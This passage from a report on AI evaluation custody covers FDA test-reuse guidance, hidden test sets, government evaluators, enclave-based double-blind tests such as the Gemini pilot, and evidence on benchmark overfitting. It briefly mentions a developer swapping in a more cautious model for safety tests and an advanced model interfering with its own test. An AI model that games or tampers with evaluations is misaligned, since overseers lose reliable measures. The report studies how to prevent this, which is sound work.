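The guidance, which the FDA last revised in September 2022, discourages reusing test cases and recommends acquiring new ones, because an algorithm can unintentionally become tuned to a test set. A manufacturer that still wants to reuse cases should show that doing so doesn't unreasonably bias the results, and the FDA recommends five controls for reuse.

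| What the manufacturer should do | How it helps |
|---|---|
| Draw each test at random from a larger database that keeps growing | Fewer cases appear in two tests |
| Retire scans made with outdated equipment or methods | The test still resembles current practice |
| Set a small, fixed limit on how often it uses each case | No case can influence many versions |
| Keep the data behind a "firewall" that only the regulatory assessment team can cross | The people who build the algorithm see only summary results |
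| Log every use, with who ran it, the conditions and the summary result | The FDA can check how often the manufacturer has used the data |

The larger the database, the fewer cases repeat from one test to the next. If a manufacturer draws 500 cases at random from a database of 1,000, then draws 500 from the full database again for its next test, about 250 cases will appear in both. With a database of 5,000, only about 50 will.

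The log should cover earlier tests on the same data, including those with unreported results, so that the FDA can tell how many versions the manufacturer tried before getting a good score. It should also show that the manufacturer had finished the algorithm before running it on the test set.

The FDA also asks for separate results on reused and new cases. Suppose software finds 90% of the polyps in 300 reused cases and 80% in 100 new ones. Reporting only the overall figure of 87.5% would hide a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance and may mean the manufacturer tuned the software to the reused cases. With only 20 new cases, the same gap could easily be due to chance. The FDA accepts that results for these smaller groups will be less precise, but considers the pattern useful.

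Doctors can also learn a test's cases. In a clinical study, they read scans with and without the software, and they may remember a scan from an earlier study. The companion guidance, FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), therefore recommends new readers for every study that reuses data. If the manufacturer has changed only how the software displays its marks, without retraining the algorithm, new readers may be enough to make the old cases usable again.

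Both documents are recommendations, so a manufacturer can propose another approach that meets the legal requirements. The manufacturer stores the cases, runs the test and maintains the firewall. The FDA sees the detailed results in the application, but it depends on the manufacturer to keep an honest log. This arrangement is much cheaper for the regulator than holding the data itself, but it gives less protection against a company willing to cheat.

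### A shared collection of medical scans

A custodian other than the manufacturer could hold the scans and test many companies' software on them. The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), which researchers set up in August 2020 to speed up work on COVID-19, keeps part of its collection hidden for this purpose. It isn't a government agency. *MIDRC-MetricTree* reports that a US government research institute funds it, the University of Chicago hosts it, and three professional societies in radiology and medical physics jointly lead it.

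Hospitals send scans to MIDRC in batches. The centre publishes about 80% of its scans and sequesters about 20%, according to *Sequestration of imaging studies in MIDRC* (Baughan, Whitney and colleagues, 2023).

1. It checks whether it already has scans from any of the patients. If so, the new scans join that patient's old ones, so nobody has scans in both parts.
2. It sorts the remaining patients into groups with the same combination of hospital, type of scan, COVID status, race, age, sex and ethnicity.
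3. Within each group, it assigns patients at random, about 80% to the open part and 20% to the sequestered part.

To test a developer's software, the centre draws a set of cases suited to the task from the sequestered scans and estimates how well the software performs on them, without ever giving the developer direct access to the cases.

Baughan and colleagues, who included FDA staff, compared this method with simple random assignment by dividing the same 5,000 patients 2,000 times each way. Their method matched the two parts more closely on most characteristics, but it didn't help with the rarest groups. Only 17 of the patients were American Indian or Alaska Native, so the sequestered part would receive three or four of them, too few to measure how well software works for that group. The full collection combines many batches, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

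Matching the open and sequestered parts of MIDRC's collection makes overfitting easier to detect. The two parts should be about equally difficult, so a developer who trains on some of the open scans and tests on others should get nearly the same score on the sequestered ones. A large gap would suggest a problem with the developer's work. The collection also has the hidden set and similar open set that Thresholdout requires.

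The close match between the open and hidden parts is a drawback for certification. Each hospital has patients in both, so software that has learned the peculiarities of one hospital's scanners will do well on that hospital's hidden cases. A buyer elsewhere would learn more from a test on hospitals that contributed nothing to the open part.

### Government tests of general AI

In July 2026 NIST extended its approach to AI models in general with the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). In its road map (NIST, 2026), it invites outside organisations to contribute private datasets, each with a task to perform. Developers submit models, and NIST runs them and publishes the scores. An organisation that contributes data learns how well leading models do its task without running the test itself. NIST promises to protect the data and the models as controlled government information,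 but it must rely on contributors to keep their own copies private.

NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests at launch, all of which require a model to interpret images. One has 641 trials on controlling quantum dots, tiny semiconductor devices that can hold single electrons. Another has 10,000 trials on checking variations in human genomes, and the third has 3,000 on recognising public safety emergencies. These tasks are specialised, and NIST's *FAQs* warn that results may not carry over to other data and tasks. None of the three tests would show whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

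The UK AI Security Institute tests for such dangers, including help with chemical and biological weapons and with cyberattacks. Its *Early lessons* shows how a public evaluator can overfit its own test. To find out the most a model can do, testers try different prompts and tools, which they call elicitation. If they tuned these on the same tasks they later scored, they would overestimate the model's abilities, so the institute uses separate tasks for the final measurement.

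The institute also wants to help companies improve their safeguards, for example by telling them about specific attacks that worked. This is formative evaluation, so the institute would need to withhold some attacks if it wanted to retest the model. At the time, it didn't claim to certify anything, because it considered the science too immature for it to give confident assurances that a system was safe.

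*Early lessons* describes access as something the institute arranges with companies. The institute asks for a version of each model without safeguards, permission to train the model further, and guarantees that the company won't log the test prompts. A government that tests through a company's API therefore has the same problem as a private evaluator, and the paper mentions no legal power to solve it.

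In the United States, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation works on measuring general AI. A research collaboration that NIST (2026) announced in March will contribute to voluntary standards and best practices. Voluntary standards can describe how a developer should run a good test, but they don't give the government the right to test a developer's system itself.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. It lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model when the developer's documents aren't enough to judge whether the developer complies, or when the Commission is investigating serious risks. The Commission, acting through its AI Office, can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a company that doesn't provide access.

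A public authority can have the power to examine a model without having custody of a test. The AI Act's article on evaluations doesn't settle who should write the items, how many times anyone may use them, or whether the developer may keep the prompts it receives. An audit requirement due to begin in Illinois in 2028 also leaves custody unclear, because an auditor could bring its own hidden items or only check how the developer ran its tests. The most detailed rules on custody are still in NIST's agreement with face recognition companies and the FDA's non-binding guidance.

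### Capacity, politics and secrecy

The most practical objection to public custody is that governments can't test enough models. AITE had results from only one model at launch, and NIST planned to accept very few more in the first phase. NIST hopes eventually to offer hundreds of tests, but says this depends on its capacity and on how many organisations take part. A limit of one submission every four months suits a company that releases face recognition software once or twice a year, but it would leave out most versions of a language model that its developer updates every few weeks.

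The AI Security Institute begins with quick automated tests and does longer ones only when there is a reason. The automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and a report. If they reveal something worrying, people spend another week or two examining it more closely. Experts then investigate the most serious cases, which can take several more weeks. The institute acknowledges that it doesn't know how often a quick test will miss a danger that a longer one would find. It is also considering doing most of the testing on an earlier, similar model, though it would then have to show that the results apply to the one the company releases.

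A regulator can also leave most of the testing to companies, as the FDA does, and concentrate on reviewing their records. It could then save its own hidden test items for a few final checks. This takes much less government time, but it gives up some of the independence that was the reason for involving the government.

Political pressure is harder to deal with. A government may want its own country's companies to do well, or may be in a hurry to use a product. Defense One (2026) describes AITE as the latest step in the Trump administration's strategy of working with major AI developers. An agency that relies on companies to volunteer their models also has a reason to stay on good terms with them. A new government can also change the agency's priorities or cut its budget.

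One protection is to decide as much as possible before anyone knows the result. The AI Security Institute says it writes and approves its methods, and even a draft report, before it receives a model. This makes it harder to change the scoring after a disappointing result. Similarly, NIST's rule that it publishes every participant's results prevents officials from releasing only the convenient ones. Neither practice stops a minister from dropping an area of testing or ruling out tests of a particular risk.

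Secrecy can also protect the authority from criticism. If some of NIST's photographs had the wrong names, developers could see that their error rates looked odd, but they couldn't inspect the photographs to find out why. NIST's agreement lets it rerun old tests when someone finds an error, but this doesn't help if nobody notices the error. Truong and colleagues rate trust in the face tests as high because NIST is neutral and has government backing, but rate the openness of the design as only moderate. NIST publishes its protocols, but outsiders see few details of each task.

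National security makes this problem worse. The AI Security Institute limits information to staff who need it and uses code names for companies and tests. It wants to share enough with developers for them to trust its results without revealing its full methods. It was still working out how to tell a developer about findings that affect national security. A company could receive a bad result that it can't fully examine, and the public might not hear about it.

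Publishing the test design would address part of this objection, but it wouldn't reveal a wrong answer key or a badly written question. To find those, someone outside the authority would need permission to read the hidden items.

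## The case for dividing custody so that no party sees everything

A test of a commercial AI model involves two secrets, the test items and the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. Usually one side has to give up its secret. Face recognition companies give NIST their software, while an evaluator that tests a language model through an API sends its prompts to the developer. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no outside evaluator that has received a readable copy of a leading company's weights to keep its test private, so evaluators generally risk exposing their test items to the developer.

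Different organisations can write the questions, run the test and check the results. But when the model answers a question, both have to be on the same computer, and whoever controls that computer can normally copy them. Supporters of divided custody want to use hardware that prevents this copying.

### Secure enclaves and attestation

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't look into. When an enclave starts, the processor creates an encryption key and uses it to scramble everything the enclave holds in memory. The key stays inside the chip, which destroys it when the enclave stops. A technician at a cloud company who copied the memory would get only scrambled data.

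This doesn't help if the software inside the enclave sends the data to someone else. Users therefore need to check what software the enclave is running before they send it anything, which they do through remote attestation. The enclave calculates a hash of its software, which is a short string of characters. The same file always has the same hash, and changing a single character produces a completely different one. The chip signs the hash with a private key, and its manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that the signature came from a genuine chip. If the hash doesn't match the software the users agreed to, they don't send their data.

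The users also need to know which program the expected hash belongs to. Trask and colleagues recommend reproducible builds, in which the programmers publish their source code and anyone who compiles it gets an identical file with the same hash. Without this, users can tell that the enclave is running some fixed program but not what the program does.

Users still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, because they can't inspect its lowest-level software, and anyone who stole its secret keys could forge the signatures. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud company couldn't read the data or fake the results unless the manufacturer helped it. This assumes that the hardware works as intended. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) cites several successful attacks on enclaves, including one that gave processors false information about where data was in memory. Attestation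 lets users refuse versions with known flaws, but it can't reveal flaws that nobody has reported.

### Running a double-blind test

Suppose the insurance company wants to test a vendor's model on 500 hidden questions. The company won't show the vendor the questions, and the vendor won't give the company the model's weights. They could run the test with PySyft, open-source software from the non-profit OpenMined.

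1. One of them rents a computer with an enclave. This gives it no special power over the test except the ability to switch the enclave off.
2. Both ask the enclave for its signed hash and check it.
3. If their programs have to work closely together, they exchange mock versions, such as a fake model that accepts the same kind of input as the real one. Each can then write its code without seeing the other's secret.
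4. The vendor uploads its weights and the code that runs the model. The company uploads its questions and scoring code. Both send everything in encrypted form.
5. Each reads and approves the other's code. The enclave won't run any of it until both have approved.
6. The enclave gives the questions to the model and scores the answers.
7. The enclave releases the agreed results to one or both parties, then shuts down and erases the rest.

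The code may contain trade secrets too, which makes the fifth step difficult. OpenMined addresses this with a tool that lets each party black out parts of its code, as long as those parts use only functions from an agreed list. The list includes basic operations such as adding two tables of numbers, and nothing on it can send data out of the enclave. The insurance company can therefore be confident that the blacked-out code won't leak its questions, even without reading it.

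The parties also have to be careful about which results they release. If the scoring code's output were unrestricted, it could include the vendor's weights. Scores for individual questions would help the vendor train for its next attempt, so for certification the company might tell the vendor only whether it passed.

Enclaves could make hidden tests much cheaper. If developers never see the items, an evaluator can test ten models on the same 500 items instead of writing 500 new ones for each model. The evaluator would still have to limit how often each developer could retake the test, because developers could use their repeated scores to tune their models to it.

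### The Gemini pilot

On 27 August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google DeepMind had let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in this way. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested the model on prompts from MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own prompts to try to get the model to produce content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the responses.

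The MLCommons prompts covered hazards such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. They came from a reserve that no AI model had processed, unlike the official AILuminate prompts that MLCommons uses to grade companies' systems. This mattered because an enclave protects prompts only during the test and can't show whether they leaked earlier. Readers have to rely on MLCommons' records and its suppliers' confidentiality agreements to judge whether there was an earlier leak.

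AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the model's responses. The attestation covers only the software in the enclave, so readers would have to trust AVERI's grading as they would in any other test. Trask and colleagues report no scores, so the pilot provides evidence that the method can work but little evidence about how safe the model is.

The pilot's main weakness was how much the evaluators still had to trust Google, which owns Google DeepMind and also supplied the cloud computer. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, acknowledge this. Google's software for running Gemini includes proprietary code that would have taken too much work to replace, so nobody outside Google could inspect all of the software. AVERI knew and accepted this. Google publishes the source code of the enclave's operating system, but outsiders can't build an identical copy because the process uses Google's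 private signing keys. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report.

A company that wanted to read the prompts would therefore have had more opportunities than an enclave should in theory allow. The pilot was still better than sending prompts through an API and relying on the developer's promise to delete them, because the prompts were much less likely to end up in a log or a training set by accident. A more convincing demonstration would use another company's cloud and let the evaluators verify the attestation themselves.

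An earlier trial did use another company's cloud. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how OpenMined worked with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) in 2024 to run a small test on Microsoft's servers. Neither side risked a real secret, because GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's test. The researchers also left the model's design visible to both sides. The 2026 pilot was the first in which both sides put real secrets at risk.

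### Costs and scale

In the 2024 trial, preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files into the enclave, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the rest, about 96% of the time, agreeing on what to do. Participants said they would like a simple sign that everything was in order, like the padlock in a web browser.

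Trask and colleagues found in 2026 that legal agreements and code review were still the main obstacle. They say the enclave slows computation by less than 5%, but that figure comes from NVIDIA, which makes the graphics processor they used, and they did not measure the slowdown in the pilot. They don't say how much the pilot cost.

Larger models will be harder to test. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ran on one graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters would need at least 13 such processors just to store its weights, even at one byte per parameter. The processors would have to exchange data constantly, and Trask and colleagues warned in 2024 that the timing of these exchanges could reveal information about the model. They said researchers would have to solve this problem before using large clusters.

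Isaac and colleagues expect double-blind tests to be especially useful for cybersecurity and for government evaluations. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could detect an advanced model interfering with its own test, because any change to the software would change the hash and stop the run. This would require the enclave to keep checking its software, but the procedure they describe measures each layer only as it loads.

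The US government is studying these methods too. In March 2026 its AI standards centre began a research collaboration with OpenMined. According to NIST's *Announcement* (2026), the collaboration will use PySyft for evaluations in which the data, the model or the benchmark must stay confidential. One aim is to learn how to measure AI's effect on productivity at work, which may require data that employers don't want to share. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

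### Proving which model took the test

Since the evaluators in the Gemini pilot couldn't see the weights, they had no direct way to tell whether Google had loaded the model it sells. Trask and colleagues don't describe any check for this. A dishonest developer could load a more cautious version for a safety test than the one it sells.

Schnabl and colleagues designed attestable audits to prevent this. An auditor and a regulator agree on the test items and scoring code. The auditor loads these into an enclave, and the developer loads its model. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement linking the score to the hashes of the model, code and items. It then publishes the statement in a permanent public log without revealing the items or weights.

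Customers then use the model in another enclave. Before accepting any prompts, this enclave hashes the model the developer has loaded and stops if the hash doesn't match the one in the log. Otherwise, every answer comes with a signed record of which model produced it and how that model scored in the audit. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use these records in court to prove that the model driving at the time of an accident had passed an audit.

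A public log could also help with selection bias. If it listed every attempt and named the developer, a buyer could see that a vendor had tested 20 versions before one passed.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype using Llama 3.1, an open model, and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Their enclaves had limited memory and couldn't use graphics processors, which normally run large AI models, so the researchers compressed the model and ran it on ordinary processors. They compared this setup with the compressed model outside an enclave and with the original model on a graphics processor.

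| How the model ran | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed, ordinary processor, in an enclave | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Compressed, ordinary processor, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| Original, graphics processor, no enclave | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

At these speeds, a 300-token answer would take nearly three minutes in the enclave and about a second and a half on the graphics processor. The enclave run also cost about 48 times as much per token. Most of the increase came from using ordinary processors, and adding the enclave slightly more than doubled the cost. Schnabl and colleagues expect that enclaves with graphics processors could reduce this to about five times the normal cost. That is a large extra cost for a company with millions of customers, but it may be acceptable for a bank or a hospital that needs proof of which model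 it is using.

Compression also makes the result harder to interpret. If a developer audits a compressed copy and sells the original, the log can prove that the copy came from the original but not that the two behave the same way. In the prototype, their MMLU scores differed by 7.5 points, although some other settings also differed.

A developer that sells only models it has tested needs a new audit whenever it changes even one weight, because the hash changes. This would burden developers that update their models every few weeks, unless they could automate most of the audit. The audit also wouldn't cover search tools or safety filters that run outside the enclave, and these can change how the product behaves.

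Developers and auditors can depend less on a single hardware company by repeating the audit on enclaves from several manufacturers. A buyer could then accept the result if it trusted any one of those manufacturers. But repeating the audit this way puts the test items and model weights at greater risk, because a flaw in any of the enclaves could expose them.

Even a perfect attestation can't show that the test was good. If 30 of the insurance company's 500 answer keys were wrong, the enclave would mark correct answers to those questions as mistakes and sign the result anyway. In an attestable audit, the regulator is the only outside party that sees the items and could notice the errors.

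### Publishing the items after the test

*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting everyone check the test items, but only after they have been used to evaluate AI models. Its system, PeerBench, gives custody to a community of contributors who write tests and reviewers who check them.

PeerBench relies on hash commitments. Before running a test, its author calculates a hash of the items and scoring rules and records it with PeerBench. Nobody can work out the questions from the hash, especially if the author adds random characters to prevent guessing. When the author later publishes the items, anyone can recalculate the hash and check whether it matches the recorded one. An author therefore can't quietly remove the questions that a favoured model got wrong.

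The prototype works like this.

1. A contributor submits a hash commitment for a new test.
2. A central server arranges for every registered model to take the test once. The contributor scores the responses and keeps a record.
3. At least three randomly assigned reviewers look at a small random sample of the items, which they see as images to make copying harder. They rate the test from −1 to 2.
4. The server uses the ratings and the contributor's reputation to decide how much the test should count.
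5. The server eventually retires the test and publishes the items, responses, scores and reviews. It never uses the test for a new score again.

Contributors and reviewers also pay a deposit, which they can lose if they cheat.

This gives outsiders a chance to find the faulty answer keys that a permanently secret test would hide. They can do so only after the test has affected models' scores, however, so the early reviews still matter. The proposed formula for the weight of a test is

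max{0, 0.7 × quality + 0.3 × min(2, reputation/100)}

where quality is the average rating, with more weight for reviewers who have better reputations. A test with a rating of 1 from a newcomer with no reputation has a weight of 0.7. A test with a rating of 0 from a contributor with a reputation of 200 has a weight of 0.6, so an established contributor's poor test counts for almost as much as a newcomer's decent one. Wohnig and colleagues say the formula may change.

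The rule for judging reviewers has a similar weakness. It bases their reputation on how closely their ratings match the consensus, so a reviewer who alone notices a serious error could lose standing for reporting it.

A commitment also can't show how the author chose the items. Suppose two models can each solve half of all the problems in a field. An author who tries many problems on both, then keeps only those that the first model solves and the second doesn't, can make the first look far better. Wohnig and colleagues see a related bias in *Humanity's Last Exam*, a difficult benchmark. They say its organisers kept only questions that five selected models had failed. This puts those five at a disadvantage against any new model. Committing to the final list of questions would not have changed this bias.

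A dishonest contributor could also give a developer the items in advance. To discourage this, PeerBench compares scores across contributors and penalises those whose results look suspicious. This may catch a contributor whose test strongly favours one company, but would be less reliable if several contributors colluded.

PeerBench also sends items to developers' servers, so it has the same risk of exposure as other tests that use APIs. A developer could save the items sent to its first model and train a second model on them before PeerBench retires them. Wohnig and colleagues acknowledge this risk and treat a new model's score as preliminary until PeerBench has retired every test that was in use when the model arrived.

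Wohnig and colleagues also describe a safer schedule, in which all registered models take a secret test at the same time and the server then publishes it. No developer can use the items for a later attempt, but developers have to wait for the next round, and contributors have to keep writing new tests. Scores from different rounds are also harder to compare. The researchers prioritized immediate scores in the prototype but eventually want to offer both schedules.

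A custodian could publish a hash commitment to the test items, test every model inside an enclave, and publish the items once it stopped using them. Developers couldn't save the items for their next models, and outsiders could eventually check the answer keys. But the custodian could never safely publish questions that might help someone build a biological weapon. A few people with clearance would have to check those, and everyone else would have to trust their judgment.

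## Does repeated use mislead about level, ranking or both?

Hidden items, submission limits and secure enclaves all cost money, and they are worth it only if repeated use of a test makes its results much less reliable. Defenders of open tests argue that scores may drift upwards while the ranking of systems stays correct, and that developers mostly need the ranking. Researchers can check this by writing a new test to the same specification as a heavily used one and running existing systems on both.

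### New images for ImageNet and CIFAR-10

The best-known check came before large language models dominated the field. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two benchmarks that researchers had used intensively for almost ten years. They took new images from the same sources as the originals and followed the original labelling instructions. They then ran models from a decade of research on the resulting 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

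Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the models' ranking hardly changed.

| Benchmark and model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet, NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
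| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |

Chance can't explain drops this large, since the margin of error on 10,000 images is about one point. Either researchers had tuned their models to the old images, or the new images were harder. Recht and colleagues found that newer models lost less accuracy than older ones. If tuning had caused the drop, the newer models should have lost more, because they came after more years of tuning on the same images. Each point gained on the original CIFAR-10 test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one, and each point gained on the original ImageNet test corresponded to about 1.1.

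Accuracy depended heavily on how difficult the images were. The researchers built three new ImageNet test sets that differed in how many crowd workers had agreed that a picture showed the named object. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was about 12 points lower on one new set and 2 points higher on another, although the researchers had checked the labels in both.

They also describe a simple model of how a harder test can lower every score without changing the order. If a system has skill s, and the difficulty of the items follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its accuracy is

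Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Suppose σ is 1 and the average difficulty rises by half a unit. A system that scored 80% falls to 69%, and one that scored 60% falls to 46%. The stronger system loses less and stays ahead, much as in the retest. The researchers offer this as an illustration and don't claim that it is the true explanation.

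Their result doesn't rule out all overfitting. If tuning had raised every model's score by the same amount, the models' ranking would have stayed the same. To detect that, they would have needed new images drawn at random from the same pool as the old ones, and they knew of no such set for either benchmark.

### Public and final scores on Kaggle

Kaggle's competitions do provide a random draw of this kind, because Kaggle usually splits the test items at random into a public part, for the live ranking, and a private part, for the final result. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared scores on the two parts in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

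The most detailed analysis covered the 34 competitions that used simple accuracy. In 29 of these, the average public score was within about 2 points of the average private score, with no general tendency to be higher. The other five had larger gaps, but they also had obvious faults. One hadn't divided its items randomly, and the other four had very little independent data. For example, one of those four had only 90 public items, and another had recordings from only seven people.

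The most popular of the 34 contests received 35,247 submissions and had about 249,000 public items. If a single attacker had made all those submissions, the voting attack described earlier could have added about 12 points to a score on a yes-or-no test of that size. In fact, even the top tenth of submissions scored almost the same on both parts. In another of the four largest contests, the top submissions' public scores were too high by about one point.

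Some overfitting probably occurred. Blum and Hardt mention many complaints on Kaggle's forums about inflated public scores, and Roelofs and colleagues often found more large gaps between public and private scores than chance would produce, especially among the top submissions. But with so many test items, even a tiny gap can be statistically significant. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for protection against adaptive overfitting, 20 times the size of SWE-bench Verified. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) found that public and private scores still generally move together, though with considerable variance.

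The Kaggle study is stronger evidence about level than about ranking. Roelofs and colleagues chose not to analyse changes in rank because, when many entrants have nearly equal scores, small random differences can change their order even without overfitting.

### Why the damage was smaller than the theory allows

The worst-case theory covers an entrant who uses the scores to work out the answer key. Most entrants are trying to do the task, and in these competitions improving at the task seems to have been easier than overfitting the test by much.

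Recht and colleagues suggest two other reasons. Researchers may in effect follow the Ladder, described earlier. The second reason is that they choose from a narrower range of models than the theory allows. They train their models with similar methods on the same data and discard any that fit the training data badly, so a thousand submissions may contain few real alternatives. Image models did make many of the same mistakes on CIFAR-10. We can't tell from the retests which of these reasons matters more.

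Neither reason offers much protection when developers choose their own training data, as they do for language models.

### New maths problems for language models

GSM8K is a set of primary-school maths problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI, produced a new version with 1,205 problems, called GSM1k, and described it in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024).

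1. Human writers saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones with a similar number of steps.
2. Reviewers checked each problem, and other people solved it without seeing the intended answer. The team discarded it if the answers differed.
3. The team removed more problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

GSM1k and GSM8K seem well matched. People trying to pick out the one GSM1k problem in a group of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Under a time limit, people solved slightly more GSM1k problems than GSM8K problems, so GSM1k may be a little easier.

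Some models still scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them, while the leading models of the time, including GPT, Gemini and Claude, did about equally well on both sets. Models that were more likely to generate the text of GSM8K problems also tended to drop more, with a rank correlation of 0.6, which suggests that some models had partly memorised the test.

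Unequal drops can change the ranking. A model that scores 76% on the old test and loses 8 points on the new one falls behind a model that scores 72% on both. Larger gaps between models are less likely to be reversed. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, a model more than 25 times its size.

The leading models may have avoided a drop because their developers removed test items from the training data, or because the models could solve the problems without remembering them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have protected only its largest model from contamination.

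These results are from 2024, so they are weak evidence about current models. GSM8K was also close to saturation by then, with the best models scoring over 95%. A model that can solve nearly every problem gains little by memorising the answers.

### Practising for a type of question

Fresh items can expose memorised answers, but they don't show how much a model was trained on that type of question. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. A developer might add multiple-choice questions to the training data, or choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark scores. The three researchers don't regard this as cheating, but some developers do much more of it than others.

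They tested 56 base models, meaning models that had not yet had the further training that turns them into chatbots. They compared models trained before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report such practices, using the formula

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where A is accuracy, C is the computing power used in training, c is the point on the log scale at which models begin to beat guessing, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average advantage for the same computing power. It was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

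The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 maths examples for GSM8K. Afterwards, they found no significant difference between newer and older models. Models also moved by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking and 4.8 in the MMLU ranking, with largest moves of 21 and 16 places. Some of this movement probably came from weak models that had been guessing before the extra training, so their original order meant little.

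Two more experiments suggest that practice caused the newer models' advantage. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave the extra training to copies of the older models, the copies gained a similar lead over the originals. They also tested all the models on ARC and HellaSwag, two benchmarks that usually score a model by which answer it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant advantage on these. But when the researchers listed the possible answers in the prompt, as in MMLU, the newer models scored higher than the older ones on the same questions.

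Memorising the questions would probably have helped in both formats, so familiarity with multiple choice is the better explanation. When the researchers did the reverse with MMLU and stopped listing the choices, the newer models' advantage disappeared. An MMLU with new questions in the old format would therefore probably have given much the same misleading ranking.

A drawback of equal preparation is that the result depends on the extra training data. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) reports that one model's score on a maths test varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset used for the extra training. The paper's alternative trains each model on a single question with a known answer, so that it learns the format. The model then answers each benchmark question repeatedly, without seeing the rest of the answer key,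 and is rewarded when an answer matches its most common answer to that question.

They tried this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and on versions that other researchers had trained further to improve its reasoning. In published results, these versions scored about 27 points higher than the original on average, but the gap almost disappeared after equal preparation. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model, kept an advantage. The published scores came from several papers, so differences in test conditions may explain part of the published gap.

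Wang and Heckel trained models on half the questions of one benchmark and tested them on the other half to check for overfitting. Accuracy was nearly the same on both halves.

Familiarity from earlier training can affect a comparison between models even when every test item is newer than the models. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) reports evidence of this in models that forecast a series of numbers, such as daily measurements. It tests them on data recorded after all of them had been released. Most gaps between the leading models were too small to be statistically reliable.

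### When a school district changed tests

Schools had a similar problem long before language models. When officials judge schools by a test, teachers have good reason to prepare pupils for that specific test. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied a large, poor urban district in the United States that had replaced one commercial test, which they call Test C, with another, Test B. Four years after the district last used Test C, the researchers gave it to 840 third-grade pupils in 36 schools.

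The table gives the median school's maths result as a grade equivalent. A score of 3.7 is the level of a typical pupil in the seventh month of third grade.

| Year | Test | Median school |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Test C, in its last year as the district's test | 4.25 |
| 1987 | Test B, in its first year | 3.7 |
| 1990 | Test B, in its fourth year | 4.3 |
| 1990 | Test C, which the researchers gave again | 3.83 |

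Scores fell when the new test was introduced and recovered as schools got used to it, while performance on the old test declined. After the researchers adjusted for the tests' different national comparison groups, the median school scored about six months lower on Test C than on Test B.

Pupils might have tried less hard on a test that didn't count. To check this, the researchers gave another group a parallel form of Test B, with different questions written to the same specification. This group's scores on the parallel form were within a month of their official scores. The researchers couldn't separate the effects of motivation, extra practice and teaching of specific questions, which might have offset one another. But low motivation alone is unlikely to explain a six-month gap.

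The parallel form is also a fresh test as defined here, and it showed no inflation. The gap appeared only when pupils took a test with a different design. A third group took a test that covered the same content as Test B but included open-ended questions. After the researchers used results from other districts to adjust for the harder format, these pupils scored seven months lower in maths than on Test B and three months lower in reading.

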